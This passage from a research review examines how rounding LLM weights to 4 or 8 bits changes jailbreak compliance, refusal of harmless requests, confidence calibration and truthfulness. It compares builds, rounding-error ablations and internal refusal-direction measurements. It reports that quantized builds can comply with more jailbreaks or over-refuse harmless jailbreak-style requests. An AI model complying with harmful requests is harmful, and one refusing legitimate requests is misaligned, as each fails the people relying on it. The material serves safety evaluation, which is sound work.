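| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

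With a forced start, the judge flagged harmful content in 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit build's, a rise of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without seeing which build wrote each reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels showed a larger rise of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4).

Most replies hit the study's 128-token limit, which probably explains much of the gap. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to deliver what the prompt asked for, while the judge tended to count it only if the harmful content had already appeared.

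The human estimate is also much less precise. Kaya labelled all 101 Qwen2.5-3B pairs on which the judge's two labels differed, but only 50 of the other 461. The 101 pairs contribute about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from the sample of 50, where changing one label can move the estimate by nearly three points. The direction of the shift is better established than its size. Among the 101 pairs, Kaya found only the 4-bit model's reply harmful in 34 and only the original model's reply harmful in 9.

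Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. With a free start, the original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). Compliance fell by only 1.3 points in the 8-bit build. Kaya first noticed the 4-bit drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, then confirmed it on these 400. The second test was worthwhile because Qwen3-4B's ten-point rise on the first set shrank to 3.8 points on the second and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

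The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Its refusal rate on 210 of these rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its rate on plainly worded harmless requests from XSTest hardly changed. The model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in the jailbreak style, but no better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned the test on jailbreak-style harmless requests in advance, and the interval for the rise runs from 1.4 to 10.0 points, so the test needs repeating.

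The results also partly fill the gap in the audits on over-refusal. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused 12.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, down from 21.0%, which is an improvement for users. Quantization can evidently either increase or decrease over-refusal.

### Taking the rounding error apart

To find out whether these shifts depended on the size of the rounding error or on its pattern, Kaya built models with false rounding errors. The true error, E, is the rounded weight minus the original weight, W. For the four weights in the 4-bit example from the first section, the errors are −0.02, 0, −0.03 and −0.04. Kaya changed them in four ways:

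- The mirror image, W − E, reverses every error, giving +0.02, 0, +0.03 and +0.04.
- A shuffle keeps the same errors but deals them out to different weights in the same group, for instance as −0.04, 0, −0.02 and −0.03.
- A Gaussian version replaces the errors with random noise of the same overall size.
- A scaled copy, W + aE, multiplies every error by the same number a, here ½ or 2.

If the inputs to the four weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the true errors raise the output by 0.05, the mirrored errors lower it by 0.05, and the shuffled errors raise it by only 0.01. A whole model has many layers that can distort or cancel such changes, so Kaya had to test whether its behaviour would follow the same pattern.

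Kaya first checked the construction by adding the true error to the 16-bit weights. This reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points. The other results, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffles | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
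| Three Gaussian versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Across the six random versions, refusal changed by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and both intervals include zero. The real builds differed from those averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points, and both differences are statistically clear. If any disturbance to the weights were enough to cause the shift, the random versions should have shifted refusal the same way.

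The mirror and scaled copies point to the same conclusion. For an error of modest size, the change in a model's output is approximately

change ≈ a · Σ gᵢEᵢ + a² · c

Here gᵢ is how strongly the output responds to weight i, and c is the effect of curvature for that error. The first term changes sign when *a* does, but the second does not. *DiscQuant* (2025) argues that the first term dominates when a model's weights are rounded. The slope can be steep for a particular text even if it is zero on average. Earlier researchers had assumed the first term was zero because training stops where the average slope is zero.

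Half the difference between the real build and its mirror image estimates the part that reverses: +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum estimates the part that stays the same: +1.6 and −3.3. The reversing part is larger in both models, and behaviour changed almost in proportion to a. (Even the half-size error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, although it barely changed the likelihood of ordinary text.)

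The evidence that the rounding itself changes refusal is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffles averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and the overall average was near zero only because the Gaussian versions tended to shift refusal in the opposite direction. The shuffles may have kept part of the shift because shuffling within a group leaves the group's total error unchanged, which preserves any effect of that total. Up to a third of Llama's shift may also come from a general tendency to refuse more when disturbed, since −3.3 points of it did not reverse.

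An arbitrary disturbance can also change refusal noticeably, though the direction depends on its pattern. One of the Gaussian versions made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, with an interval that excludes zero. Calling the effect "specific to the rounding error" therefore doesn't mean that rounding is uniquely harmful. The real 4-bit error changed Llama's refusal more than any of the six random ones did, but six are too few to tell whether its effect was exceptional or just at the large end of what random disturbances produce.

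### Other ways of rounding

Different quantization methods leave different errors at about the same bit width, so they offer a more realistic version of the same test.

| 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced only Qwen's shift, and MXFP4 reproduced only Llama's. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, though it still changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Its higher bit count doesn't explain the lack of a significant shift in Qwen, because an mlx-lm build with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted Qwen by 4.1 points. The name of the method doesn't reliably predict the shift either. In Kadadekar's audit, which used different software and prompts, the judged refusal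 rate of an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell by over 20 points.

The MXFP4 result for Llama fits this pattern less well. MXFP4's errors were almost unrelated, weight by weight, to those of the default build (cosine similarity 0.07), yet MXFP4 pushed the model in the same direction, and further. This could be a coincidence or an effect of MXFP4's somewhat larger errors, but the methods may also share some feature that a weight-by-weight comparison misses.

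Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found a similar dependence on the pattern of rounding errors in a larger model and a harmless behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for a control model trained on neutral sequences. Quantizing to 4 bits with HQQ raised the 55% to 64%, while NF4, another 4-bit method, cut it to 29%, although the two methods' errors differed in size by only about 4%. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups changed the gap over the controls to between 0.2 and 1.6 times its original size.

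HQQ widened the gap by about a third, while its mirror image narrowed it by only a tenth, so the effects were less symmetric here. A similarly strong preference learned from text openly about pandas was much more stable under both methods. Developers train refusal openly too, so it may also be more stable than the hidden preference. However, the two kinds of training also changed the weights by different amounts, and Masud and Shefa could not separate the effects.

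### What happens inside the model

If a rounding error makes a model more likely to comply, researchers might be able to detect the change in its activations without generating replies. They would most naturally measure along the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones.

Quantization leaves this direction almost intact. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the directions in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after 8-bit quantization and AWQ, and found cosine similarities of 0.99 or higher. Removing the direction from the compressed models' activations still made them comply with harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why quantized models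 stay safer than pruned ones, which have had some of their weights deleted. But they reported attack rates only for the original and pruned models, and Kadadekar's worst builds lost refusals even though the direction was nearly intact.

The refusal direction can stay the same while a model's position along it changes, so Kaya measured each model's position just before it generated its first token. In the forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had moved 0.80 units away from refusal, and its mirror image had moved 0.13 units toward it. The distance also grew with the size of the error, as one would expect if this movement caused the extra compliance.

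Other builds moved nearly as far without complying more. A Gaussian version of Qwen moved 0.66 units and MXFP4 moved 0.61, but neither changed its behaviour significantly. In the free start, the default 4-bit build moved even further, by 1.42 units, and its compliance did not rise. The correlation between position and behaviour was not significant across 15 builds of Qwen and was barely significant across 14 builds of Llama. The double-size error changed Llama's behaviour most, but it moved Llama the wrong way along the direction.

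Recognizing a dangerous prompt is separate from refusing it. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters internally distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones before writing anything. The score is the chance that a dangerous prompt triggers more danger-related words inside the model than a harmless one does. Quantizing to 8 bits changed the score by no more than 0.011. Quantizing to 4 bits had an uneven effect. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 0.895 to about 0.854, but its share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. A drop in an internal score therefore does not always mean more harmful replies, and an internal score can also miss a real change.

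Internal structure may be more informative for other kinds of quantization. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the cache that holds the results of processing earlier tokens in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They argue that such losses depend on whether the channels that carry refusal also have extremely large activations. Their result shows that low precision can damage refusal in models larger than Kaya's, but they quantized the cache rather than the weights, and nobody has shown that this overlap predicts how a W4A16 build affects refusal.

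### What larger studies could settle

Kaya's evidence is the most direct available, but it comes from three small models made by two companies. In all the tests of net shifts, the models always produced their most likely next token, whereas chatbots usually sample. The judge was itself a 4-bit Qwen model. Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only the replies with forced openings, so Llama's shift has no human check, though a second automatic judge, Llama Guard, also found a drop (7.2 points). The two settings used different requests, so it isn't clear whether Qwen's shift depends on the forced opening or on the requests.

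Repeating the experiment on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters would show whether these shifts shrink with size, as flip rates on ordinary benchmarks tend to. Using 50 or 100 random versions of each error instead of six would let researchers tell whether real rounding errors change refusal more than random ones of equal size, or only differently. Testing several quantized builds of the same large model against the same random versions would show whether results like MXFP4's reflect a shared tendency. If they do, developers could measure part of the risk once per model. If refusal instead rises in some builds and falls in others, a safety test of one 4-bit build will do little to predict how another behaves.

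## Does quantization make a model's confidence less reliable?

Benchmark scores count right answers but don't measure confidence or refusal. Rounding weights to 8 bits usually changes confidence little. At 4 bits, models tend to stay about as confident as before, or become slightly less so, while getting fewer answers right. Much of the measured loss of reliability therefore comes from lower accuracy, which a benchmark already shows. Quantization is a greater risk for systems that use confidence to decide whether to answer, because two models that lose the same amount of accuracy can end up answering very different numbers of questions.

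### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, about 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, and so on. Most of the studies below measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, rather than asking the model to state how confident it is.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

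ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the original model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.9, and 80 are right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the gap is 0.10. If the quantized build keeps its confidence at 0.9 but gets 74 right, the gap is 0.16.

Accuracy would reveal that problem, because it fell by six points. But if the build got the same 80 answers right with a confidence of 0.97, the gap would be 0.17 and accuracy would not change. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* gives an example of a question with two options where both models choose the same answer, but the original gives it a probability of only 0.51 and the build gives it 0.95.

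ECE can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 88% of the time, both averages are 0.90 and the gap is zero. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they hold fewer answers, so chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. With 20 answers per bin at a confidence of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 0.08. Some researchers instead use adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of answers in every bin.

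ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

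### Less confidence in the true answer, the same in the chosen one

In an early test, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) applied 4-bit GPTQ to 13 models from four families and compared each quantized model with its original on six commonsense benchmarks. Calibration error generally rose. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-7B's error was 37.8 out of 100 before quantization and rose by about four points. In some cases the error fell, for instance by almost three points for the smallest BLOOM model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Confidence shifted most on questions where the original model had been unsure, which are also the questions with small margins.

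Their best-known finding is that quantized models become less confident in the true answer. However, their HellaSwag results for models of about 7 billion parameters show that confidence in the chosen answer hardly changed (all figures are percentages).

| Model | Original's accuracy | Confidence in chosen answer | Confidence in true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.5 | 96.3 → 96.3 | 46.2 → 45.2 |
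| OPT | 50.5 | 96.5 → 96.5 | 50.4 → 49.8 |
| Mistral | 61.3 | 96.9 → 96.9 | 61.1 → 59.7 |
| LLaMA | 56.9 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 56.8 → 53.7 |

The two results fit together once one works out what the last column measures. The average probability of the true answer is

a · c + (1 − a) · r

where a is accuracy, c is the model's average confidence when it is right, and r is the small probability it gives the true answer when it chooses a wrong one. With c at 0.97 and r at 0.02, an accuracy of 57% gives 0.56. If accuracy falls to 53% and nothing else changes, the result is 0.52. The model is exactly as sure of its choices as before, but more of its choices are wrong.

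When a model is almost certain of every answer, its average confidence in the true answer nearly equals its accuracy. In the table, the two differ by at most 0.3 points for each original model. The drop in confidence in the true answer that Proskurina and colleagues found is statistically significant in all four models, but it mostly reflects lost accuracy. A more worrying result is that the original models had 96% confidence in their answers while getting about half of them wrong.

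### Results across models and bit widths

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found that quantization usually had a minor effect on calibration. The study compared 16-bit versions of Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models with 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes builds on five tasks. The 4-bit builds tended to be slightly less confident than the originals. Adaptive calibration error rose or stayed level in the Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral. In Llama-2-7B, it fell at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it rose on some tasks and fell on others.

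There were exceptions. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 13% of its confidence on a test of spotting toxic comments and 11% on PIQA, and the 4-bit Mistral lost 10% on HellaSwag. Llama's accuracy on the toxicity test also fell, by 14%. When confidence and accuracy fall together by similar amounts, the gap between them barely changes, so a quantized model can behave quite differently from the original even if its calibration error is stable.

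The largest rise in a recent test comes from *Bits or permutations?*, which used round-to-nearest on two small Qwen3 models and four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 0.6B | 8 | 48.7% | 0.670 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
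| 1.7B | 8 | 67.0% | 0.910 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 0.902 | 0.284 | 0.750 |

In every row, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. The smaller model's ECE rose by 0.150 at 4 bits, and 0.143 of that rise came from lost accuracy. Any tester would reject a build that had lost 14 points of accuracy, so this result is poor evidence that an accuracy check misses calibration damage.

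The fall in AUROC to 0.560 is more informative, because it means the 4-bit model's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The model had started to answer by position, choosing the option labelled A 78% of the time regardless of its content, and it was as confident in those answers as the original model had been in its own. Averaging the probabilities over four different orders of the options cut the ECE to 0.087, because a preference for a letter cancels out when each option appears under that letter once. This takes four times as much computation per answer.

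*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 4-bit AWQ made Mistral-7B's confidence less reliable in a clinical test, raising its ECE from 0.15 to 0.26 and lowering its AUROC from 0.981 to 0.935. This result comes from one model and one dataset, so it is more a warning about medical uses than evidence about quantization in general.

### Confidence on right and wrong answers

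*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection* separates answers by kind, because an average over all answers can hide what happens to each kind. The next table gives its averages for eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The GPTQ-quantized versions used randomly chosen questions as calibration data.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
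| Original | 72.3% | 0.842 | 0.707 | 0.135 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 68.8% | 0.806 | 0.682 | 0.125 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 69.5% | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.125 |

Both methods narrowed the difference by about 0.01. The GPTQ builds became less confident in all their answers. Their confidence fell about as much as their accuracy, and their ECE rose by only 0.002. The NF4 builds remained as confident as before but got fewer answers right, and their ECE rose by 0.015. GPTQ therefore changed confidence more than NF4 did, but a tester who compared only ECE would conclude that GPTQ had not changed confidence.

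The narrowing is small. Some answers flip after quantization, so each average covers a slightly different set of questions than before, and this may explain some of the narrowing without a change in confidence on any particular question.

In this comparison, a developer watching for any decline at all would have noticed it more often in accuracy than in calibration. Across the 72 combinations of model and dataset in all nine benchmarks, NF4 lowered accuracy in 85% and raised ECE in 67%. For the GPTQ builds, the figures were 83% and 61%.

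### Does confidence hold up equally across subjects?

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, compared a 5-bit build of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Q5_K_M) with the 16-bit original on 3,000 trivia questions in four subjects. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's written answer. Cacioli used AUROC and the M-ratio to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio divides a measure of that separation by a measure of how well the model does the task, which should make easy and hard subjects comparable.

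| Subject | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

The subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC at both precisions, but by M-ratio, arts went from worst at 5 bits to best at 16. Cacioli concludes that the model's underlying ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is stable, and that the M-ratio ranking changed because the ratio divides by task performance, which quantization changed by different amounts in different subjects.

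That seems the right reading, though the reshuffling may be mostly noise. The M-ratio is unstable when its denominator is small, as it was in several of these subjects. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of zero between the two M-ratio orders, but the published figures give −0.2, and swapping arts and history, which were almost tied at 5 bits, would change it to +0.4. The model also sampled its answers at random, and without a second run of the original model, we can't tell how much the M-ratios vary between runs. With one model and four subjects, the result is a reason to distrust the M-ratio when comparing precisions, but not good evidence that quantization damages confidence in some subjects more than others.

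### What rescaling can repair

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide the model's score for every option by the same number, T, before turning the scores into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Developers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on questions with known answers.

In the example of 100 answers, the build had a confidence of 0.9 and got 74 right. If each question has two options, dividing the scores by 2.1 turns 0.9 into 0.74, and the calibration gap disappears. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the build chooses the same options as before and still gets 74 right, where the original got 80. With two options, the order of the confidences across questions also stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

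*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection* confirms this in practice. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, fitting the best temperature for each model and dataset moved the NF4 builds' ECE from 0.015 above the original's to 0.050 below it. This comparison favors the builds, since the original's confidence apparently had no such correction. In a separate test that covered many kinds of 4-bit build, the builds chose the same option as the original on 82.5% of questions both before and after rescaling. Rescaling improved their calibration but made them less faithful to the original, as the average difference between their margins and the original's grew from 0.153 to 0.239.

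More flexible corrections, which adjust each option's score separately, can change the model's answers. One of them raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered agreement with the original model to 77.7%. That trade might suit a developer who cares only about capability, but not one who needs the quantized model to match the original.

### Answering only above a threshold

Some systems answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold and pass the other questions to a person. To set the threshold, the developer takes questions with known answers and finds the lowest confidence at which the error rate among the answers given is still acceptable, with an allowance for chance. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a standard version of this procedure, conformal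 risk control, with an error limit of 10%. They split 1,172 school science questions in half 500 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. They refitted the threshold for each precision.

| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit → 4-bit | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% → 84.6% | 84.9% → 75.6% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 79.3% | 69.5% → 61.8% | 6.7% → 6.5% |
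| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% → 74.1% | 29.4% → 5.8% | 5.4% → 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed below the 10% limit for every model at every precision. It exceeded the limit in 8 to 15% of individual splits, above the procedure's 5% target. The unquantized models also exceeded it in 9 to 11% of splits, so quantization was not the main reason.

Refitting the confidence threshold kept errors down by reducing the number of questions the models answered. All three models lost about three points of accuracy at 4 bits, but Qwen and Llama stopped answering about a tenth of the questions they had previously answered, while Gemma stopped answering four-fifths. The accuracy scores alone would have suggested similar losses. Gemma's confidence was already a poor guide to its errors at 16 bits, so its threshold was probably in a range where the error rate changes slowly with confidence. In that range, a slight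 rise in the error rate requires a much higher threshold to offset it.

If the developer keeps the original's threshold instead, the quantized model may exceed the error limit without any change in its benchmark score. Suppose the original answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 48 of them wrong, an error rate of 8%. It would have got 172 of the other 400 wrong, so its accuracy on the full set is 78%. Suppose quantization changes no answers but raises the model's confidence on 150 of those 400 questions from just below the threshold to just above it, and 45 of those 150 answers are wrong. The quantized model then answers 750 questions and gets 93 wrong. Its error rate is 12.4%, over the 10% limit, while its benchmark accuracy is still 78%.

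Confidence can also fall. If 100 of the answered questions, 14 of them wrong, drop below the old threshold, the build answers 500 questions with an error rate of 6.8%. The system is then safer than before but sends more questions to people. Judging by average confidence on right and wrong answers, the old threshold would tend to let through more errors from an NF4 build, which stays confident as its accuracy falls, and to withhold more answers from a GPTQ build. A particular model could show the opposite pattern with either method.

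There is little direct evidence on reusing old confidence thresholds after quantization. Salem and colleagues tested an old threshold after changing the prompt, but not after changing the precision. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, the error rate with the old threshold was 20.3%. Refitting the threshold reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of questions answered from 67.4% to 36.0%. Reusing the old threshold did no harm when they made the prompt's wording more formal.

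Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, did vary the precision, using a related method, conformal prediction, that returns a set of possible answers. A threshold decides which options enter the set. Coverage is the share of questions for which the set contains the right answer, and the target was 90%. They ran eight small models in NF4 at a temperature of 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Coverage was 90.2% when the thresholds were fitted under those same settings, but it averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8% when they were fitted under 11 other combinations of precision and temperature.

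Most of that drop probably comes from temperature, since nine of the 11 combinations used a different temperature and only two differed in precision alone. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so an option at 0.10 behind a leader at 0.60 falls below 0.03 and can drop out of the set even when it is the right answer. Average coverage was also nearly the same, at 64.8%, when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged across models run at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their results show how badly an old threshold can fail, but they don't measure how much failure quantization alone would cause.

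Choosing suitable calibration data can reduce the problem during quantization. In SQuAD2, a model has to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and so whether to answer. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection* found that 4-bit GPTQ models calibrated on Wikipedia text differed from the originals by an average of 22.7 percentage points in the share of questions they treated as answerable. When three-quarters of the calibration data came from questions the original model was unsure about, the average difference was 10.0 points, or 0.9 with Llama-3.2-1B excluded. Some of those questions came from SQuAD2's own training set, so the benefit may depend on having examples close to the intended use. On ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, models calibrated on this mix matched the original's answers slightly less often than models calibrated on random task questions.

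Salem and colleagues recommend refitting the threshold whenever the precision changes, which requires a few labelled questions. With a 10% limit on the error rate and 95% confidence, the minimum is 29 answers above the threshold, all correct, and every error raises the number needed. With only 25 answers, all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 11.3%.

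## Do quantized models become less truthful?

Models quantized to 4 bits usually recall somewhat fewer facts than the originals, and a few have done much worse. At 8 bits, the few available tests mostly show little change. It is still unclear whether quantization makes a model easier to mislead, because the main study of this found the same weakness in the original models.

Truthfulness covers several abilities. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model may have learned that it is Canberra but fail to produce the name. It may answer correctly when asked plainly but say Sydney when told to lie. If it never learned the answer, it may say so or make one up. Even without quantization, models with the same score for knowledge can differ widely in how often they admit ignorance. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects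 correctly, but Llama declined to answer more often, so it made up answers for 30.0% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA, the usual benchmark for truthfulness, has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the multiple-choice form the model writes nothing. The software looks at the probability the model gives to each of several prewritten answers. The most common score, MC2, is the true answers' share of that probability, averaged over the questions:

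MC2 = P(true answers) / (P(true answers) + P(false answers))

If the true answers to a question have a combined probability of 0.04 and the false ones 0.06, the model scores 40% on it.

In the free-answer form, the model writes its own answer, and a judge decides whether that answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model could score 100% for truth by declining every question.

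Neither form measures how often a model invents facts. An MC2 of 55% doesn't mean the model makes things up 45% of the time, because the model wrote no answers and the questions were chosen to be misleading. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, comes closer because it counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess separately. In *S^3* (2026), an unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B got 826 questions right and 3,384 wrong, and did not attempt 116, so it was wrong on 80.4% of the questions it attempted.

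The two forms of TruthfulQA can also give conflicting results for the same quantized model. Kurt found that Q4_0, an older 4-bit GGUF recipe, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice score (MC2) from 54.79 to 52.68 but raised its free-answer score from 46.27 to 52.88. The free-answer score is a crude test of truth because it came from BLEU, which measures shared wording with reference answers.

### Scores by method and size

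Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, tested models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks. They concluded that quantized models perform well on most of them but struggle with TruthfulQA and with the instruction-following test IFEval. The table gives the original model's score and the change in points after quantization for four Llama models. Where GPTQ has two values, they come from two software packages.

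| Model | TruthfulQA, original | FP8 | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | IFEval, original | FP8 | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-1B | 43.82 | −0.64 | −1.90 | −1.21 | 41.61 | +1.57 | −16.01 | −10.40 |
| 3.1-8B | 54.03 | −0.22 | −0.43, −3.58 | −2.16 | 50.09 | −0.93 | −2.14, −5.28 | −2.12 |
| 3.1-70B | 59.85 | −0.05 | −0.48, −1.11 | −0.17 | 75.48 | +0.27 | −2.22, −2.77 | −0.33 |
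| 3.1-405B | 65.42 | −0.63 | −0.62 | −1.17 | 76.18 | −3.74 | −3.28 | −28.66 |

None of the TruthfulQA losses is clearly larger than noise. Lee and colleagues give no standard errors, but Kurt reports errors of about 1.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. With errors of that size, two scores have to differ by about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, though comparing the models question by question would detect smaller differences. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of a loss than any single result, since 19 of the 20 4-bit Llama builds scored below their originals. Still, truthfulness was not especially fragile by this measure, because these builds lost an average of only 1.0 point on TruthfulQA, compared with 1.8 points across the six-benchmark suite that includes it.

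Lee and colleagues based their conclusion partly on a comparison with smaller models. The 4-bit Llama-2-13B scored below the 16-bit Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, although it scored higher on most other tests. But the 16-bit 13B model also scored below the 7B model on TruthfulQA (43.95 versus 45.32), so quantization didn't cause the reversal.

The evidence on instruction following is stronger. Chance could explain a difference of up to roughly five or six points on IFEval, and both 4-bit builds of the smallest model lost far more than that. The AWQ build of the 405-billion-parameter model lost 28.66 points even though its average on the six-benchmark suite rose by 0.31, so a developer who checked only that average would have approved it. Lee and colleagues say they did not measure the original 405B model's accuracy, so its scores in their tables may come from a different setup. But the AWQ build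 also scored about 25 points below the FP8 and GPTQ builds, so either that build or its test run had a serious fault.

Most of the other IFEval losses are within the noise. Kurt's 4-bit GGUF builds of Llama-3.1-8B show no consistent loss, with scores ranging from 1.5 points below the 16-bit original to 1.3 above. The original scored 78.93 in Kurt's test but 50.09 in Lee and colleagues' test, so the test setup affected the score much more than 4-bit rounding usually does.

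### Judging plain statements

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of truthfulness in quantized models. It covers Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ and to 2 bits with AQLM. It does not include 8-bit models. The study divides truthfulness into logical reasoning, common sense and resistance to popular falsehoods, and uses TruthfulQA to measure the last of these.

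For the first two sets, the model labelled statements true or false. The logic set starts from simple facts, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", then negates them or joins two with "and" or "or". The common-sense set has 4,450 claims that people had labelled. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Build | Simple | Negated | "And" | "Or" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
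| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, better build | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, worse build | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 | 78.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
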